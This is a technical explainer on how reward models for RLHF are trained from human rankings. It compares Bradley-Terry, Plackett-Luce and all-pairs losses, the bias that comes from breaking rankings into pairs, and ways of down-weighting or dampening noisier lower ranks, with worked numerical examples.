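# Using lower-ranked human preferences in reward model training

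## How human rankings are turned into a reward model

A reward model is a machine-learning model trained on human judgements to take a prompt and a response and return a single numerical score for how good the response is. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use reward models mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers can also use the scores to pick the highest-scoring of several responses without adjusting the language model.

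Reward models are trained to stand in for human judgement mostly because reinforcement learning needs more scores than people can supply. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the method to text, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran two million episodes of reinforcement learning, each with a response that needed a score. They had 5,000 human judgements for continuing a passage in a given style and 60,000 for summarisation. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list hand-written formulas, demonstrations and feedback from other AI models as other sources of reward. But nobody has a good formula for tone or helpfulness, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

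Comparing is also easier than grading. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that people asked for absolute scores struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. Annotators (the people who supply the judgements) therefore usually compare two or more responses to the same prompt. They pick the better of two responses, or, if there are more, either pick only the best or rank the whole set.

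A full ranking of responses gives more information than a choice of the best one. Four responses can be ranked in 24 ways, but there are only four possible choices of the best. The extra information is in the lower ranks, meaning the order of the responses below the first choice. Researchers disagree about whether those ranks are as reliable as the first choice and about how a reward model should use them. Both disagreements are easier to follow with some knowledge of the standard statistical model.

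### From scores to choices

Training a reward model on comparisons requires an assumption about how scores produce choices. Usually, each response $j$ is assumed to have a true score $r_j$. The annotator perceives this score plus a random error $\varepsilon_j$ and picks the response with the highest perceived score. Rodríguez's *The Conditional Logit Model* gives the standard assumption about the errors, which is that they are independent draws from the same Gumbel distribution, a type of extreme-value distribution. The probability that an error is below $t$ is then $\exp(-e^{-t})$. The density has a single peak and a longer tail on the right.

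The choice looks arbitrary, but it makes the algebra collapse. For response $j$ to win with a perceived score of $u$, its own perceived score must land at $u$ and every other must fall below $u$. Multiplying the density for the first event by the probabilities of the others, and adding up over all values of $u$, gives

$$P(j \text{ wins}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-(u-r_j)} \exp\Big(-e^{-u}\sum_k e^{r_k}\Big)\,du = \frac{e^{r_j}}{\sum_k e^{r_k}}.$$

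(The substitution $t = e^{-u}$ does the last step.) Machine-learning researchers call the result a softmax: exponentiate every score, then divide by the total.

With only two responses the softmax reduces to

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

which is the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians who published it in 1952. The chance that one response beats another is a logistic function of the difference in their scores. A gap of one point gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, a gap of two gives 88%, and a gap of three gives 95%. As Liu and colleagues note, comparisons can only pin down differences. Adding ten to every score changes none of the probabilities, so the zero point of a reward model is a convention.

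### A ranking as repeated choice

The Plackett-Luce model extends this to rankings by treating a ranking as repeated choice. The annotator picks the best response from the full set, then the best of those that remain, and so on until one is left. Each step is a stage, and each stage is a softmax over the responses still available. For $K$ responses in ranked order, with scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$ from best-ranked to worst-ranked, the probability of the ranking is the product

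$$P(\text{ranking}) = \prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r_j}}.$$

With $K=2$, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. Econometricians call the formula the rank-ordered logit, or the exploded logit because it splits one ranking into several choices.

Take four responses, A, B, C and D, with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and an annotator who ranks them in that order.

| Stage | Responses available | Choice | Probability | Negative log |
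|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | A | 0.644 | 0.440 |
| 2 | B, C, D | B | 0.665 | 0.408 |
| 3 | C, D | C | 0.731 | 0.313 |

The first probability is $e^2/(e^2+e^1+e^0+e^{-1})$, or 7.389/11.475. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.313 for the whole ranking. (The last stage's negative log also rounds to 0.313, by coincidence.) Neighbouring responses are always one point apart, but under this model the lower choices in this example are slightly more likely to be right than the first, because each later stage has fewer lower-scored responses that could be chosen by chance.

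The multiplication is valid because of independence of irrelevant alternatives, a property that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce took as an axiom in 1959. Under this property, the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on the other options available. In the example, the annotator picks B first with probability 0.237 and C first with probability 0.087, so the odds of B over C are 2.72 to 1. After A is removed, the probabilities are 0.665 and 0.245, and the odds are still 2.72 to 1. Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, shows that the property lets an analyst calculate the choice probabilities for any subset of options from those for the full set. One set of scores therefore works for every stage of a ranking, and stage 2 is as informative about B and C as a new question about B, C and D would be.

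The same probabilities can also arise if the annotator perceives each response once, with error, and sorts the perceived scores instead of choosing repeatedly. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) restates a result Yellott proved in 1977, that sorting produces exactly the Plackett-Luce distribution when the errors are independent and Gumbel-distributed. This happens because of a peculiarity of the Gumbel distribution. The highest perceived score among B, C and D is statistically independent of the order of those three, so learning that A beat them all reveals nothing about how they compare with one another. Ragain and Ugander (2019), in *Choosing to Rank*, stress that this agreement is special, since sorting once and choosing repeatedly lead to different models of rankings under other error distributions.

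Independence of irrelevant alternatives can also fail. Rodríguez gives the standard example, in which half of all commuters take the train and the other half split evenly between a red bus and a blue bus. If the blue bus stops running, its passengers will presumably take the red one, leaving train and bus with equal shares. The softmax instead predicts two train passengers for every bus passenger, because it keeps the odds of train against red bus at 2 to 1. A set of responses has the same structure when two of them are near-copies. We would need data to tell how badly real rankings break the assumption, and whether a breakdown can look like careless ranking.

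### Three losses

Training adjusts the reward model so that people's judgements become probable under its scores. It does this by minimising a loss, which here is the negative logarithm of that probability. The three losses below differ in how much of a ranking they use.

The first-choice loss uses only stage 1:

$$L_{\text{first}} = -\log \frac{e^{r_1}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r_j}}.$$

The loss for A, B, C and D is 0.440, and it would still be 0.440 if the annotator had put D second and B last, because it doesn't depend on the order of the responses below A. Their scores still affect the loss, since they are in the denominator, and training pushes them down relative to A.

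The Plackett-Luce loss adds up every stage:

$$L_{\text{PL}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r_j}}.$$

In the example, the loss is 0.440 + 0.408 + 0.313 = 1.161. This loss is in current use. In *Steered Not Stirred*, Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026) fit rankings with it in a method for steering image, text and molecule generators.

The all-pairs loss splits the ranking into every pair it implies, treats each pair as a separate Bradley-Terry comparison, and averages:

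$$L_{\text{pairs}} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

Four responses make six pairs. Three have a gap of one point, two have a gap of two, and A against D has a gap of three. The negative logs of the sigmoids of these gaps sum to 1.242, for an average of 0.207.

The all-pairs loss is an approximation because it treats the pairs in a ranking as independent. If the Plackett-Luce model is right, the Bradley-Terry probability for each individual pair is also right, but someone who has put A over B and B over C must also put A over C. Multiplying the six pair probabilities gives 0.289, while the ranking's probability is 0.313. Six independent comparisons could come out in 64 ways, but only 24 of those are rankings. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Ragain and Ugander show that splitting a ranking into successive choices of the best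 remaining item avoids the problem, because the probabilities of all the possible rankings then add up to one without any correction, whatever model of choice is used at each stage.

With long rankings, both the pairwise loss and the Plackett-Luce loss train the reward model mostly on the order of lower-ranked responses, and each added response increases that share. Of the $K(K-1)/2$ pairs in a ranking of $K$ responses, $K-1$ include the top response, a share of $2/K$. With four responses, that is half the pairs. With nine, it is 8 of 36, and the other 28 compare only responses the annotator did not rank first. The Plackett-Luce loss for nine responses has eight stages, only one of which is the choice of the top response. For an untrained model that gives every response the same score, that stage supplies about 17% of the loss.

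### How OpenAI's annotators went from picking to ranking

Three OpenAI papers used three different formats within about two and a half years. Ziegler and colleagues showed annotators four responses and asked for the best. They used four because reading and understanding the prompt takes time, and a choice among four spreads that time over more responses than a choice between two. They trained the reward model with the first-choice loss and collected no lower ranks.

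In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) switched to pairwise comparisons. Annotators saw two summaries of a Reddit post and picked the better one. The team trained the reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss, so the difference between two summaries' scores estimated the log odds that a person would prefer one to the other. They released 64,832 of these comparisons. A pair has no lower ranks either, because the loser is just the summary the annotator did not pick.

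OpenAI began collecting full rankings with InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gave each annotator between four and nine responses to rank. Each ranking produced between 6 and 36 pairs, and the training set had about 33,000 prompts. Annotators first rated each response from 1 to 7 and then ranked them all. The interface encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, and the team dropped tied pairs before training. An annotator who found the two worst responses equally bad could therefore mark them as tied, and that pair would not be used to train the reward model.

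When Ouyang and colleagues used the all-pairs loss with all the pairs shuffled into one dataset, the network overfitted, learning the particular examples instead of anything general. Each response in a set of nine appears in eight pairs, so the network was trained on the same response in up to eight separate updates during a single pass. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together as a single batch element, so that those pairs contributed to one update. A batch of 64 prompts could then contain up to 2,304 comparisons. Grouping the pairs also saved computing, because each response had to go through the network only once, rather than once for every comparison. Accuracy on held-out comparisons improved a good deal.

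The formula divides by the number of pairs, so a prompt with nine responses has the same total weight as a prompt with four. Within a prompt, every pair counts equally, whether it compares the best response with the worst or the seventh with the eighth.

### What developers collect now

Pairs remain the most common format for human preference data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, attributes this to their simplicity and their natural fit with models like Bradley-Terry, but notes that preference datasets may also contain rankings, ratings or written critiques. Liu and colleagues likewise treat the pair as the typical unit of RLHF data. *PosterReward* (2026) describes a series of pairwise datasets for image generators, and one recent collection, HPDv3, has 1.17 million annotated comparisons.

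Many of these pairs were converted from other kinds of judgement. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, an open dataset with 66% of its comparisons in languages other than English. Each comparison is a choice of one response from four. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) analysed the English part and expanded each choice into three pairs, the chosen response against each of the others, which turned 3,144 choices into 9,432 pairs. None of these pairs compares the three rejected responses with each other. Other pairs start as ratings. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) selected its datasets partly on whether their judgements were already pairs or could be reliably converted into them.

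*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) describes another common recipe. A language model produces $N$ responses, a judge identifies the best, and the developer pairs it with either a random one of the others or the worst. Random pairing requires the judge to identify only the best response, while the other method also requires the worst but ignores how the responses in between rank. The judge need not be a person. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of open reward models, people verified some of the labels, and these guided language models that annotated the rest.

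Researchers still collect human rankings. In August 2025 OpenAI described an exercise on how its models should behave where opinions differ, in which participants ranked four candidate responses to each prompt, explained their choices and scored sets of written criteria. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released an OpenAI dataset in *CoVal* that pairs contested prompts with such criteria, and tested whether scores built from the criteria could predict human rankings outside the data that produced them. In both projects, researchers wanted people's reasons as much as their rankings, and neither project is evidence that full rankings are common in the large datasets behind everyday chatbots. Still, anyone who converts a ranking into pairs has to decide what to do with the lower ranks, and a developer who downloads the finished pairs inherits that decision, often without being able to see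 it.

A developer who does hold the full ranking has three policies to choose from. They are easiest to compare by attaching a loss weight $w_i$ to each stage of the Plackett-Luce loss:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{K-1} w_i \log \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r_j}}.$$

One policy uses every rank equally by setting all the weights to 1. The all-pairs loss of Ouyang and colleagues does the same with pairs instead of stages. Another policy gives lower ranks less weight, for instance 1, 0.5 and 0.25 for the three stages of the A-B-C-D ranking. A variant leaves the weights unchanged and multiplies the scores at later stages by a dampening parameter, usually between 0 and 1, to represent noisier choices there. The remaining policy, truncation, keeps the first choice or the first few ranks and sets every later weight to 0. With weights of 1, 0 and 0, the loss for A, B, C and D is the first-choice loss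 again, and the annotator's ordering of the last three has no effect.

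## The case for using every rank equally

A developer who believes the Plackett-Luce model is correct should set every stage weight to 1. Under that model, an annotator's choice between the eighth- and ninth-best responses depends on the same scores as the choice of the best one, so discarding the lower choice loses precision and there is no bias for it to correct. This follows from standard likelihood theory and can be shown with a reward model that has only one parameter.

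### What each stage adds

Suppose a reward model gives A, B, C and D the scores 2θ, θ, 0 and −θ, and training only has to find θ, which scales the gaps between the scores. The true value of θ is 1, which gives the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1 from the earlier example. We write $x_j$ for the multipliers 2, 1, 0 and −1.

The log probability of a ranking is a sum with one term per stage. Differentiating the term for stage $i$ with respect to θ gives

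$$x_i - \sum_{j \ge i} p_j x_j,$$

where $x_i$ belongs to the response the annotator picked and $p_j$ is the model's probability of picking response $j$ from those still available. It is the observed value minus the expected one. At θ = 1 this difference averages zero at stage 1, and it also averages zero at stages 2 and 3, whichever responses the earlier choices removed. Training on any one stage, or on any weighted mix of stages, therefore leads to the right θ given enough data. (That holds if the lower responses stay in the denominator at stage 1. Deleting them from the data altogether is a different operation and can introduce bias.)

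The stages do affect the precision of the estimate. Fisher information is the variance of the derivative above, and in large samples the variance of the best estimate is one divided by the total information. The information from a stage is the variance of $x$ among the available responses, weighted by their chances of being picked. Averaged over the possible earlier choices, it is 0.617 at stage 1, 0.493 at stage 2 and 0.260 at stage 3. The total information is the sum of these amounts, because the later differences average zero whatever happened earlier. With more parameters, the information becomes a matrix, and the matrices add in the same way.

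| Stage weights | Information per ranking | Standard error of θ with 1,000 rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.370 | 0.027 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 1.140 | 0.030 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.617 | 0.040 |

A developer with only first choices would need about 2,200 prompts to match 1,000 full rankings. Giving lower ranks less weight loses 17% of the information, so if it is a mistake, it is a much smaller one than discarding them.

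### How much longer rankings help

The gain depends on how many responses the annotator ranks. In the simplest case, all the responses are equally good, and a choice among $s$ of them carries information proportional to $1 - 1/s$. This is 1/2 for a pair, 8/9 for nine responses, and always less than 1, so a single choice is never worth more than two pairwise comparisons. The information in a full ranking of $K$ responses is proportional to the sum of $1 - 1/s$ for every $s$ from $K$ down to 2. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) proves a limit on the precision of any unbiased estimate, and the same sum appears in that limit. The next table gives the sum as an equivalent number of independent pairwise comparisons.

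| Responses | Worth of a first choice | Worth of a full ranking | Pairs in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 6 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 12.3 | 36 |

Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, prove a version of this for the task of finding a good item among $n$. A learner repeatedly picks a set of $k$ items, sees feedback that follows the Plackett-Luce model, and uses it to pick the next set. It must end up with an item that would beat the best one with probability above $1/2 - \epsilon$, and may fail with probability at most $\delta$. If the feedback is only the winner of each set, the learner needs on the order of

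$$\frac{n}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

rounds, and $k$ does not appear. A larger set tests more items at once, but a good item also wins less often against more rivals, and the two effects cancel. If the feedback ranks the top $m$ items, the requirement falls by a factor of $m$. Saha and Gopalan show that no algorithm can do better than this order and give two that reach it up to logarithmic factors.

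Finding one good item is easier than scoring every response a language model might write. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, study a setting closer to the second problem. A prompt arrives at each of $T$ rounds, an algorithm chooses up to $K$ responses whose scores are most uncertain on average, and an annotator ranks them. The true score is a linear function of $d$ known features. If every set has $K$ responses, their bound on how far the final policy falls short of the best one is $d/\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithmic factors. Ranking eight responses instead of two therefore halves the bound, as would running four times as many rounds. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a shortfall smaller than the order of $d/(K\sqrt{T})$, so there may be a bit more to gain from long rankings than their method achieves.

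Earlier guarantees of this kind got worse as rankings got longer, which made little sense because a longer ranking contains all the shorter ones. Lee and colleagues' result suggests that the problem was in the proofs. *Learning Rich Rankings* (Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander, 2023) covers the case without features, where each of $n$ items has its own score. It bounds the expected squared error of the Plackett-Luce estimate by a constant times $n$ divided by the number of full rankings. This matches a known lower bound, so no other estimator could improve on the rate.

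These results are measured per annotation, but ranking nine responses takes longer than picking the best of nine, so the table above would look less impressive per hour of annotation. People can also rank only so many options at once. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) restricts its analysis to short rankings for this reason and cites a recommendation to ask for preferences over no more than seven options, though Ouyang and colleagues asked for up to nine.

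### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Most of this theory concerns the Plackett-Luce loss, but InstructGPT's developers used the all-pairs loss. Statisticians call the conversion of rankings into pairs "rank-breaking". One objection to it is that the pairs from one ranking are not independent.

The dependence does not bias the estimates. Each pair still follows Bradley-Terry if Plackett-Luce is true, so its contribution to the derivative of the loss averages zero at the true scores. A sum of terms that average zero also averages zero, whether or not the terms are correlated. Zhu and colleagues prove that the all-pairs and Plackett-Luce estimators both converge on the true parameters, assuming that scores are linear in fixed features and that annotators follow Plackett-Luce. (Fixed features correspond to training only the last layer of a network. Ouyang and colleagues trained more than that.)

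However, training on only the three adjacent pairs in A-B-C-D introduces bias, even though the other three pairs follow from them. In the running example, A beats D in 95% of rankings. But when A wins, B or C usually falls between them, and the pair is left out of the data. In the rankings where A and D are adjacent, A is ahead only 83% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model fit to that comparison would estimate a gap of 1.6 points instead of the true 3, and more data would not correct the error.

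Azari Soufiani and colleagues worked out the general rule, which Khetan and Oh restate. An analyst who compares the response at some position with any response below it must compare it with every response below it. Using all the pairs satisfies the rule, and so does comparing the first choice with each of the others. Pairing the first choice with a random loser is also safe, because the draw ignores the order of the losers. But pairing the best response with the worst, a common way to make preference pairs, exaggerates differences even when the ranker follows Plackett-Luce perfectly. In rankings that put A and D at opposite ends, A is on top 99.6% of the time, which implies a gap of 5.6 points.

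The guarantee for using all pairs covers only complete rankings. Khetan and Oh warn that using every available pair from a partial order can give estimates that never converge to the true values. Ouyang and colleagues dropped tied pairs when training InstructGPT, so some of their data were partial orders. It is hard to say how much this mattered, because Khetan and Oh assume that the analyst fixes the pattern of missing comparisons in advance, whereas InstructGPT's annotators chose where to put ties.

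Treating dependent pairs as independent loses some precision. When the responses are equally good, the all-pairs estimate from a ranking of four is as precise as an estimate from 3.6 independent comparisons, while the Plackett-Luce estimate is as precise as one from 3.8. For a ranking of nine, the figures are 10.8 and 12.3. Zhu and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations with three features and between 10 and 500 rankings. Both estimates converged, but the Plackett-Luce estimate had smaller errors, and the difference was larger with nine responses than with four.

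Stated confidence suffers more. An analyst who counts a ranking of nine as 36 independent comparisons claims over three times the information that the estimate really uses, and reports standard errors about 45% too small. The remedy is to treat the whole ranking as the unit of data. If $H$ is the average curvature of the all-pairs loss (summed over pairs) and $G$ is the derivative contributed by one ranking, the large-sample variance with $n$ rankings is

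$$\frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\,\mathrm{Var}(G)\,H^{-1}.$$

The middle term accounts for the correlations between pairs. Developers rarely report standard errors for a reward model, but these errors can affect which policy is chosen. Zhu and colleagues show that choosing the action with the highest estimated score can fail badly. In one example with four possible actions, the resulting policy stays at least 0.1 below the best one on average, however much data there is. Their fix is to penalise actions whose scores are uncertain. A developer who did that with standard errors half the right size would penalise those actions too little.

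Better weights can recover the lost precision. Khetan and Oh note that weights can differ between stages without causing bias, as long as all pairs within a stage have the same weight. They recommend weighting each pair by one divided by the number of responses ranked below the winner. With four responses, the three pairs from stage 1 get 1/3 each, the two from stage 2 get 1/2 each, and the last pair gets 1. In simulations with 1,024 items and partial rankings of sets of 128, these weights matched the full Plackett-Luce likelihood, and equal weights did worse. If the Plackett-Luce model is right, the usual all-pairs loss already gives the bottom of the ranking too little weight, and reducing that weight further would need a reason from outside the model.

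It's less clear that the Plackett-Luce loss is better in practice. Lee and colleagues got better results with the all-pairs loss. This doesn't contradict Zhu and colleagues, who compared exact estimates from a large, fixed dataset. Lee and colleagues' algorithm takes one approximate step at a time, and the loss also determines which responses it selects for feedback next. When preferences are nearly certain, small changes in some probabilities can cause large changes in others. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a paper on learning rewards from rankings by vision-language models, cites a proof by Xu and Kankanhalli that Plackett-Luce is less fragile than Bradley-Terry in this situation. Neither finding bears on whether to keep the lower ranks, since both losses use all of them.

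### When later choices are noisier

The more serious objection is that every guarantee above assumes equal noise at every stage. Zhu and colleagues mention in a footnote that one could divide all the scores by a temperature, which they set to 1. But that temperature would be the same for the whole ranking, while an annotator who reads carefully to find the best response and then hurries through the rest has a different temperature at each stage.

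Suppose that A, B, C and D keep the same true scores as in the one-parameter example, but the annotator's later choices are noisier, with a dampening parameter of 0.5 at stages 2 and 3. Fitting stage 1 alone still gives θ = 1. Fitting stages 2 and 3 alone gives 0.5, because halving the scores produces the same choice probabilities as halving the differences between them. The equally weighted Plackett-Luce loss fits one θ to all three stages and converges to 0.69, while the all-pairs loss converges to 0.73.

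So the theorems' first conclusion, that the estimates converge on the true scores, no longer holds. The efficiency results also lose most of their meaning, because they compare how tightly estimates cluster around the true scores. With 1,000 rankings, the Plackett-Luce estimate would have a standard error of about 0.02 but would be off by 0.31. By the large-sample formulas, which are only a rough guide here, the bias outweighs the saving in variance after about a dozen rankings. A real reward model has far more parameters to fit, so variance would still matter with many more rankings.

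The harm from the bias depends on how the scores are used. Shrinking every gap by the same proportion leaves the order of the responses unchanged, so it doesn't affect a developer who only wants the highest-scoring response. In reinforcement learning, a developer could undo the shrinkage by rescaling the reward.

The shrinkage need not be uniform, however. Suppose a clear explanation adds 1.5 points to a response and a polite tone adds 1. For some prompts, the annotator chooses at stage 1 between two responses that differ only in tone. For others, one response is far better than two more that differ only in clarity, so the annotator compares those two at stage 2, with half-strength scores. The reward model learns that politeness is worth 1 point and clarity about 0.75, so it will rank a polite, muddled response above a clear, brusque one, the reverse of the annotator's preference. Truncation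 would avoid this reversal in principle, but the reward model would then learn very little about clarity, because the far better response wins stage 1 nearly every time.

Saha and Gopalan's result holds up better, since dampened choices still favour the better item. Take the top four ranks from a large set of nearly tied items, where each stage is about equally informative. If the dampening parameter is $\lambda$ at every stage after the first, pooling $m$ stages equally multiplies the signal by $1 + (m-1)\lambda$ and the noise by $\sqrt{m}$. A ranking is then worth roughly

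$$\frac{(1 + (m-1)\lambda)^2}{m}$$

first choices. With no dampening, that gives the full factor of four. With $\lambda = 0.5$ it gives about 1.6, so keeping every rank still pays. The break-even point is $\lambda = 1/3$. If the lower ranks are pure guesswork, the ranking is worth a quarter of a first choice, and the developer would have done better to ignore everything below the top.

The assumption can also fail for reasons other than unequal noise. Seshadri and colleagues point out that people who rank by repeatedly eliminating the worst option generally produce a different family of distributions from people who repeatedly pick the best. A more flexible model that they fitted to Irish election ballots predicted first preferences about as well as Plackett-Luce did, and the next few preferences much better. They suggest that many voters rank one party's candidates and then stop. If so,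 those lower preferences are quite orderly, and Plackett-Luce is the wrong model for them.

Later choices contain information even when they are noisier. In the example with a dampening parameter of 0.5, a developer who knew that value and built it into the likelihood would recover θ = 1 without bias. Stages 2 and 3 would then add 0.33 units of information to the 0.62 from stage 1, an increase of about half.

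## The case for giving lower ranks less weight

The middle policy, based on that last calculation, is to estimate how noisy each stage is and weight it accordingly. A professional gambler and several econometricians worked out how to do this long before reward models existed.

### Dampened scores

Benter (2008), in *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems*, a chapter that first appeared in 1994, reports good results from five years of betting on horses with a computer model. The Plackett-Luce model has a weakness at the racetrack. As Gormley and Murphy (2007), in *Exploring Voting Blocs within the Irish Electorate*, explain, it gives horses that rarely win too small a chance of finishing near the front. Benter's remedy was to multiply the scores at each stage by a dampening parameter $\lambda_i$:

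$$P(\text{ranking}) = \prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{\lambda_i r_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{\lambda_i r_j}}.$$

If $\lambda_i$ is 1, stage $i$ works as in the Plackett-Luce model, and if it is 0, every remaining option is equally likely to come next. Values in between shrink the log odds. For example, if $\lambda_2$ is 0.8, the log odds of one option over another are a fifth smaller at stage 2 than at stage 1. The first parameter has to be fixed at 1, because otherwise doubling every score and halving every parameter would give the same probabilities.

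Econometricians reached the same formula by thinking about survey respondents. *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data* (Hausman and Ruud, 1987) lets the amount of noise differ between stages, which gives the heteroscedastic (varying-noise) rank-ordered logit. *A multinomial and rank-ordered logit model with inter- and intra-individual heteroscedasticity* (Castelein, Fok and Paap, 2020) writes this model with a noise scale $\sigma_i$ that divides the scores at stage $i$. This is the same as multiplying the scores by a dampening parameter $\lambda_i = 1/\sigma_i$, so a noise scale of 2 is a dampening parameter of 0.5.

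Gormley and Murphy estimated parameters of 1, 0.73 and 0.18 for the first three preferences in an Irish exit poll, though econometricians dispute whether such figures measure careless choice. The next table applies these parameters to responses A, B, C and D, which have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The last two columns give the gradient of the log probability with respect to the chosen response's score, which is how strongly training pushes that score up.

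| Stage and choice | $\lambda$ | Probability, undampened | Probability, dampened | Push, undampened | Push, dampened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: A | 1 | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.356 | 0.356 |
| 2: B | 0.73 | 0.665 | 0.583 | 0.335 | 0.304 |
| 3: C | 0.18 | 0.731 | 0.545 | 0.269 | 0.082 |

With dampening, the lower choices are less likely to be right than the first, and the probability of the whole ranking falls from 0.313 to 0.205. The odds of choosing B over C are 2.72 to 1 at stage 1 but 2.08 to 1 at stage 2. Independence of irrelevant alternatives still holds within a stage, but no longer across stages.

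The push on the chosen score is $\lambda_i(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the dampened probability of the choice. At stage 3, dampening lowers the predicted probability that C beats D, so $1-p_i$ rises from 0.269 to 0.455, but the multiplier of 0.18 cuts the push to 0.082. At stage 2 these effects nearly cancel. Information falls faster than the push, roughly with the square of $\lambda_i$, so a stage-3 choice between C and D carries only about 4% as much information about the gap between them as it would without dampening.

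The same correction works for the all-pairs loss. Each pair uses the dampening parameter from the stage at which its winner left the set, so the term for B against D becomes $\log \sigma(0.73(r_B - r_D))$. This requires knowing the winner's rank, which a file of finished pairs may not include.

### How loss weights differ

Instead of changing the probabilities, a developer could also give stage 3 a loss weight of 0.18, but this affects the scores differently.

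Dampening changes the score gap at which training settles, while a loss weight changes only how strongly a stage pushes the scores. Suppose again that C is one point ahead of D. With the loss weight, if the annotator picks C, the push in C's favour is 0.18 × 0.269, or 0.048. If the annotator picks D, the push the other way is 0.18 × 0.731, or 0.132. With dampening, the two pushes are 0.082 and 0.098. Training settles where the pushes balance on average. With the loss weight, they balance at a one-point gap if C wins 73% of the time, the same as with no weight. With dampening, they balance at that gap if C wins 54.5% of the time.

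If all stages are equally noisy, any positive loss weights leave the estimate consistent and change only its variance. If later stages are noisier, the stages favour different estimates, and the weights determine how much each one influences the result. In the one-parameter example with dampened later stages, equal weights gave an estimate of 0.69, when the true θ was 1. Loss weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 raise the estimate to 0.80, and weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 raise it to 0.93. Weighting removes the bias completely only when the later weights are zero, which is truncation. Modelling the dampening correctly also removes the bias, but still uses the later stages.

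But dampening can do harm when all stages are equally noisy. If the developer assumes a parameter of 0.5 in that case, ordinary choices at stages 2 and 3 count as evidence of very large gaps during training, and the estimate settles at 1.31.

| Training method | Estimate of θ if all stages are equally noisy | Estimate of θ if the true parameter is 0.5 at stages 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.00 | 0.69 |
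| Loss weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Assumed dampening of 0.5 at stages 2 and 3 | 1.31 | 1.00 |
| First choice only | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These are large-sample values, and the true θ is 1 in every case. Loss weights are the safer choice for a developer who has no evidence about the noise, since at worst they waste some data when the noise is equal. Dampening is better for a developer who has measured the noise. The bottom row is unbiased in both columns, so the middle policy's only possible advantage over truncation is precision.

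### When annotators differ in ability

One dampening parameter per stage treats all annotators alike. Fok, Paap and van Dijk (2012), in *A rank-ordered logit model with unobserved heterogeneity in ranking capabilities*, suppose instead that people differ in how far down they can rank. An earlier version of their model appears in the thesis by van Dijk (2009), in *Essays on Finite Mixture Models*. Someone in class $k$ ranks the top $k$ options according to their true preferences and orders the rest at random. With $K$ options, the probability of a ranking from a member of class $k$ is

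$$P(\text{ranking} \mid k) = \frac{1}{(K-k)!}\prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r_j}}.$$

The factorial is the number of possible orders for the leftover options. The analyst can't observe which class a person belongs to, so the model averages over the classes, using shares $\pi_0, \dots, \pi_{K-1}$ that it estimates together with the preferences. Van Dijk argues that a single cut-off wastes good data. If 10% of people can only pick a favourite and 90% can rank everything, an analyst who uses a single cut-off and wants to avoid bias must discard everyone's lower ranks.

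Suppose 30% of annotators can only pick the best response, 30% can rank the top two and 40% can rank all four. An annotator who ranks the responses A, B, C, D then has a 57% chance of being able to rank all four, compared with 32% for one who puts D above C. These probabilities act as loss weights in training, because the gradient from stage 3, the choice between the last two responses, is multiplied by the probability that the annotator was able to make that choice. Unlike fixed loss weights, they depend on the ranking, and they come from a full probability model. If the model is right, they introduce no bias.

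Van Dijk tested the model with those same shares in 10,000 simulations, each with 1,000 people ranking four options. For one coefficient with a true value of 1, the average estimate was 0.62 from the standard model of full rankings, 1.01 from first choices alone, and 1.04 from the class model, or 1.00 when van Dijk ruled out people who rank entirely at random. Across the nine coefficients, the class model's root-mean-squared error was about 7% to 25% smaller than that from first choices alone, and 19% to 28% smaller with that restriction. Getting a 25% reduction from a larger sample instead would require surveying about 78% more people.

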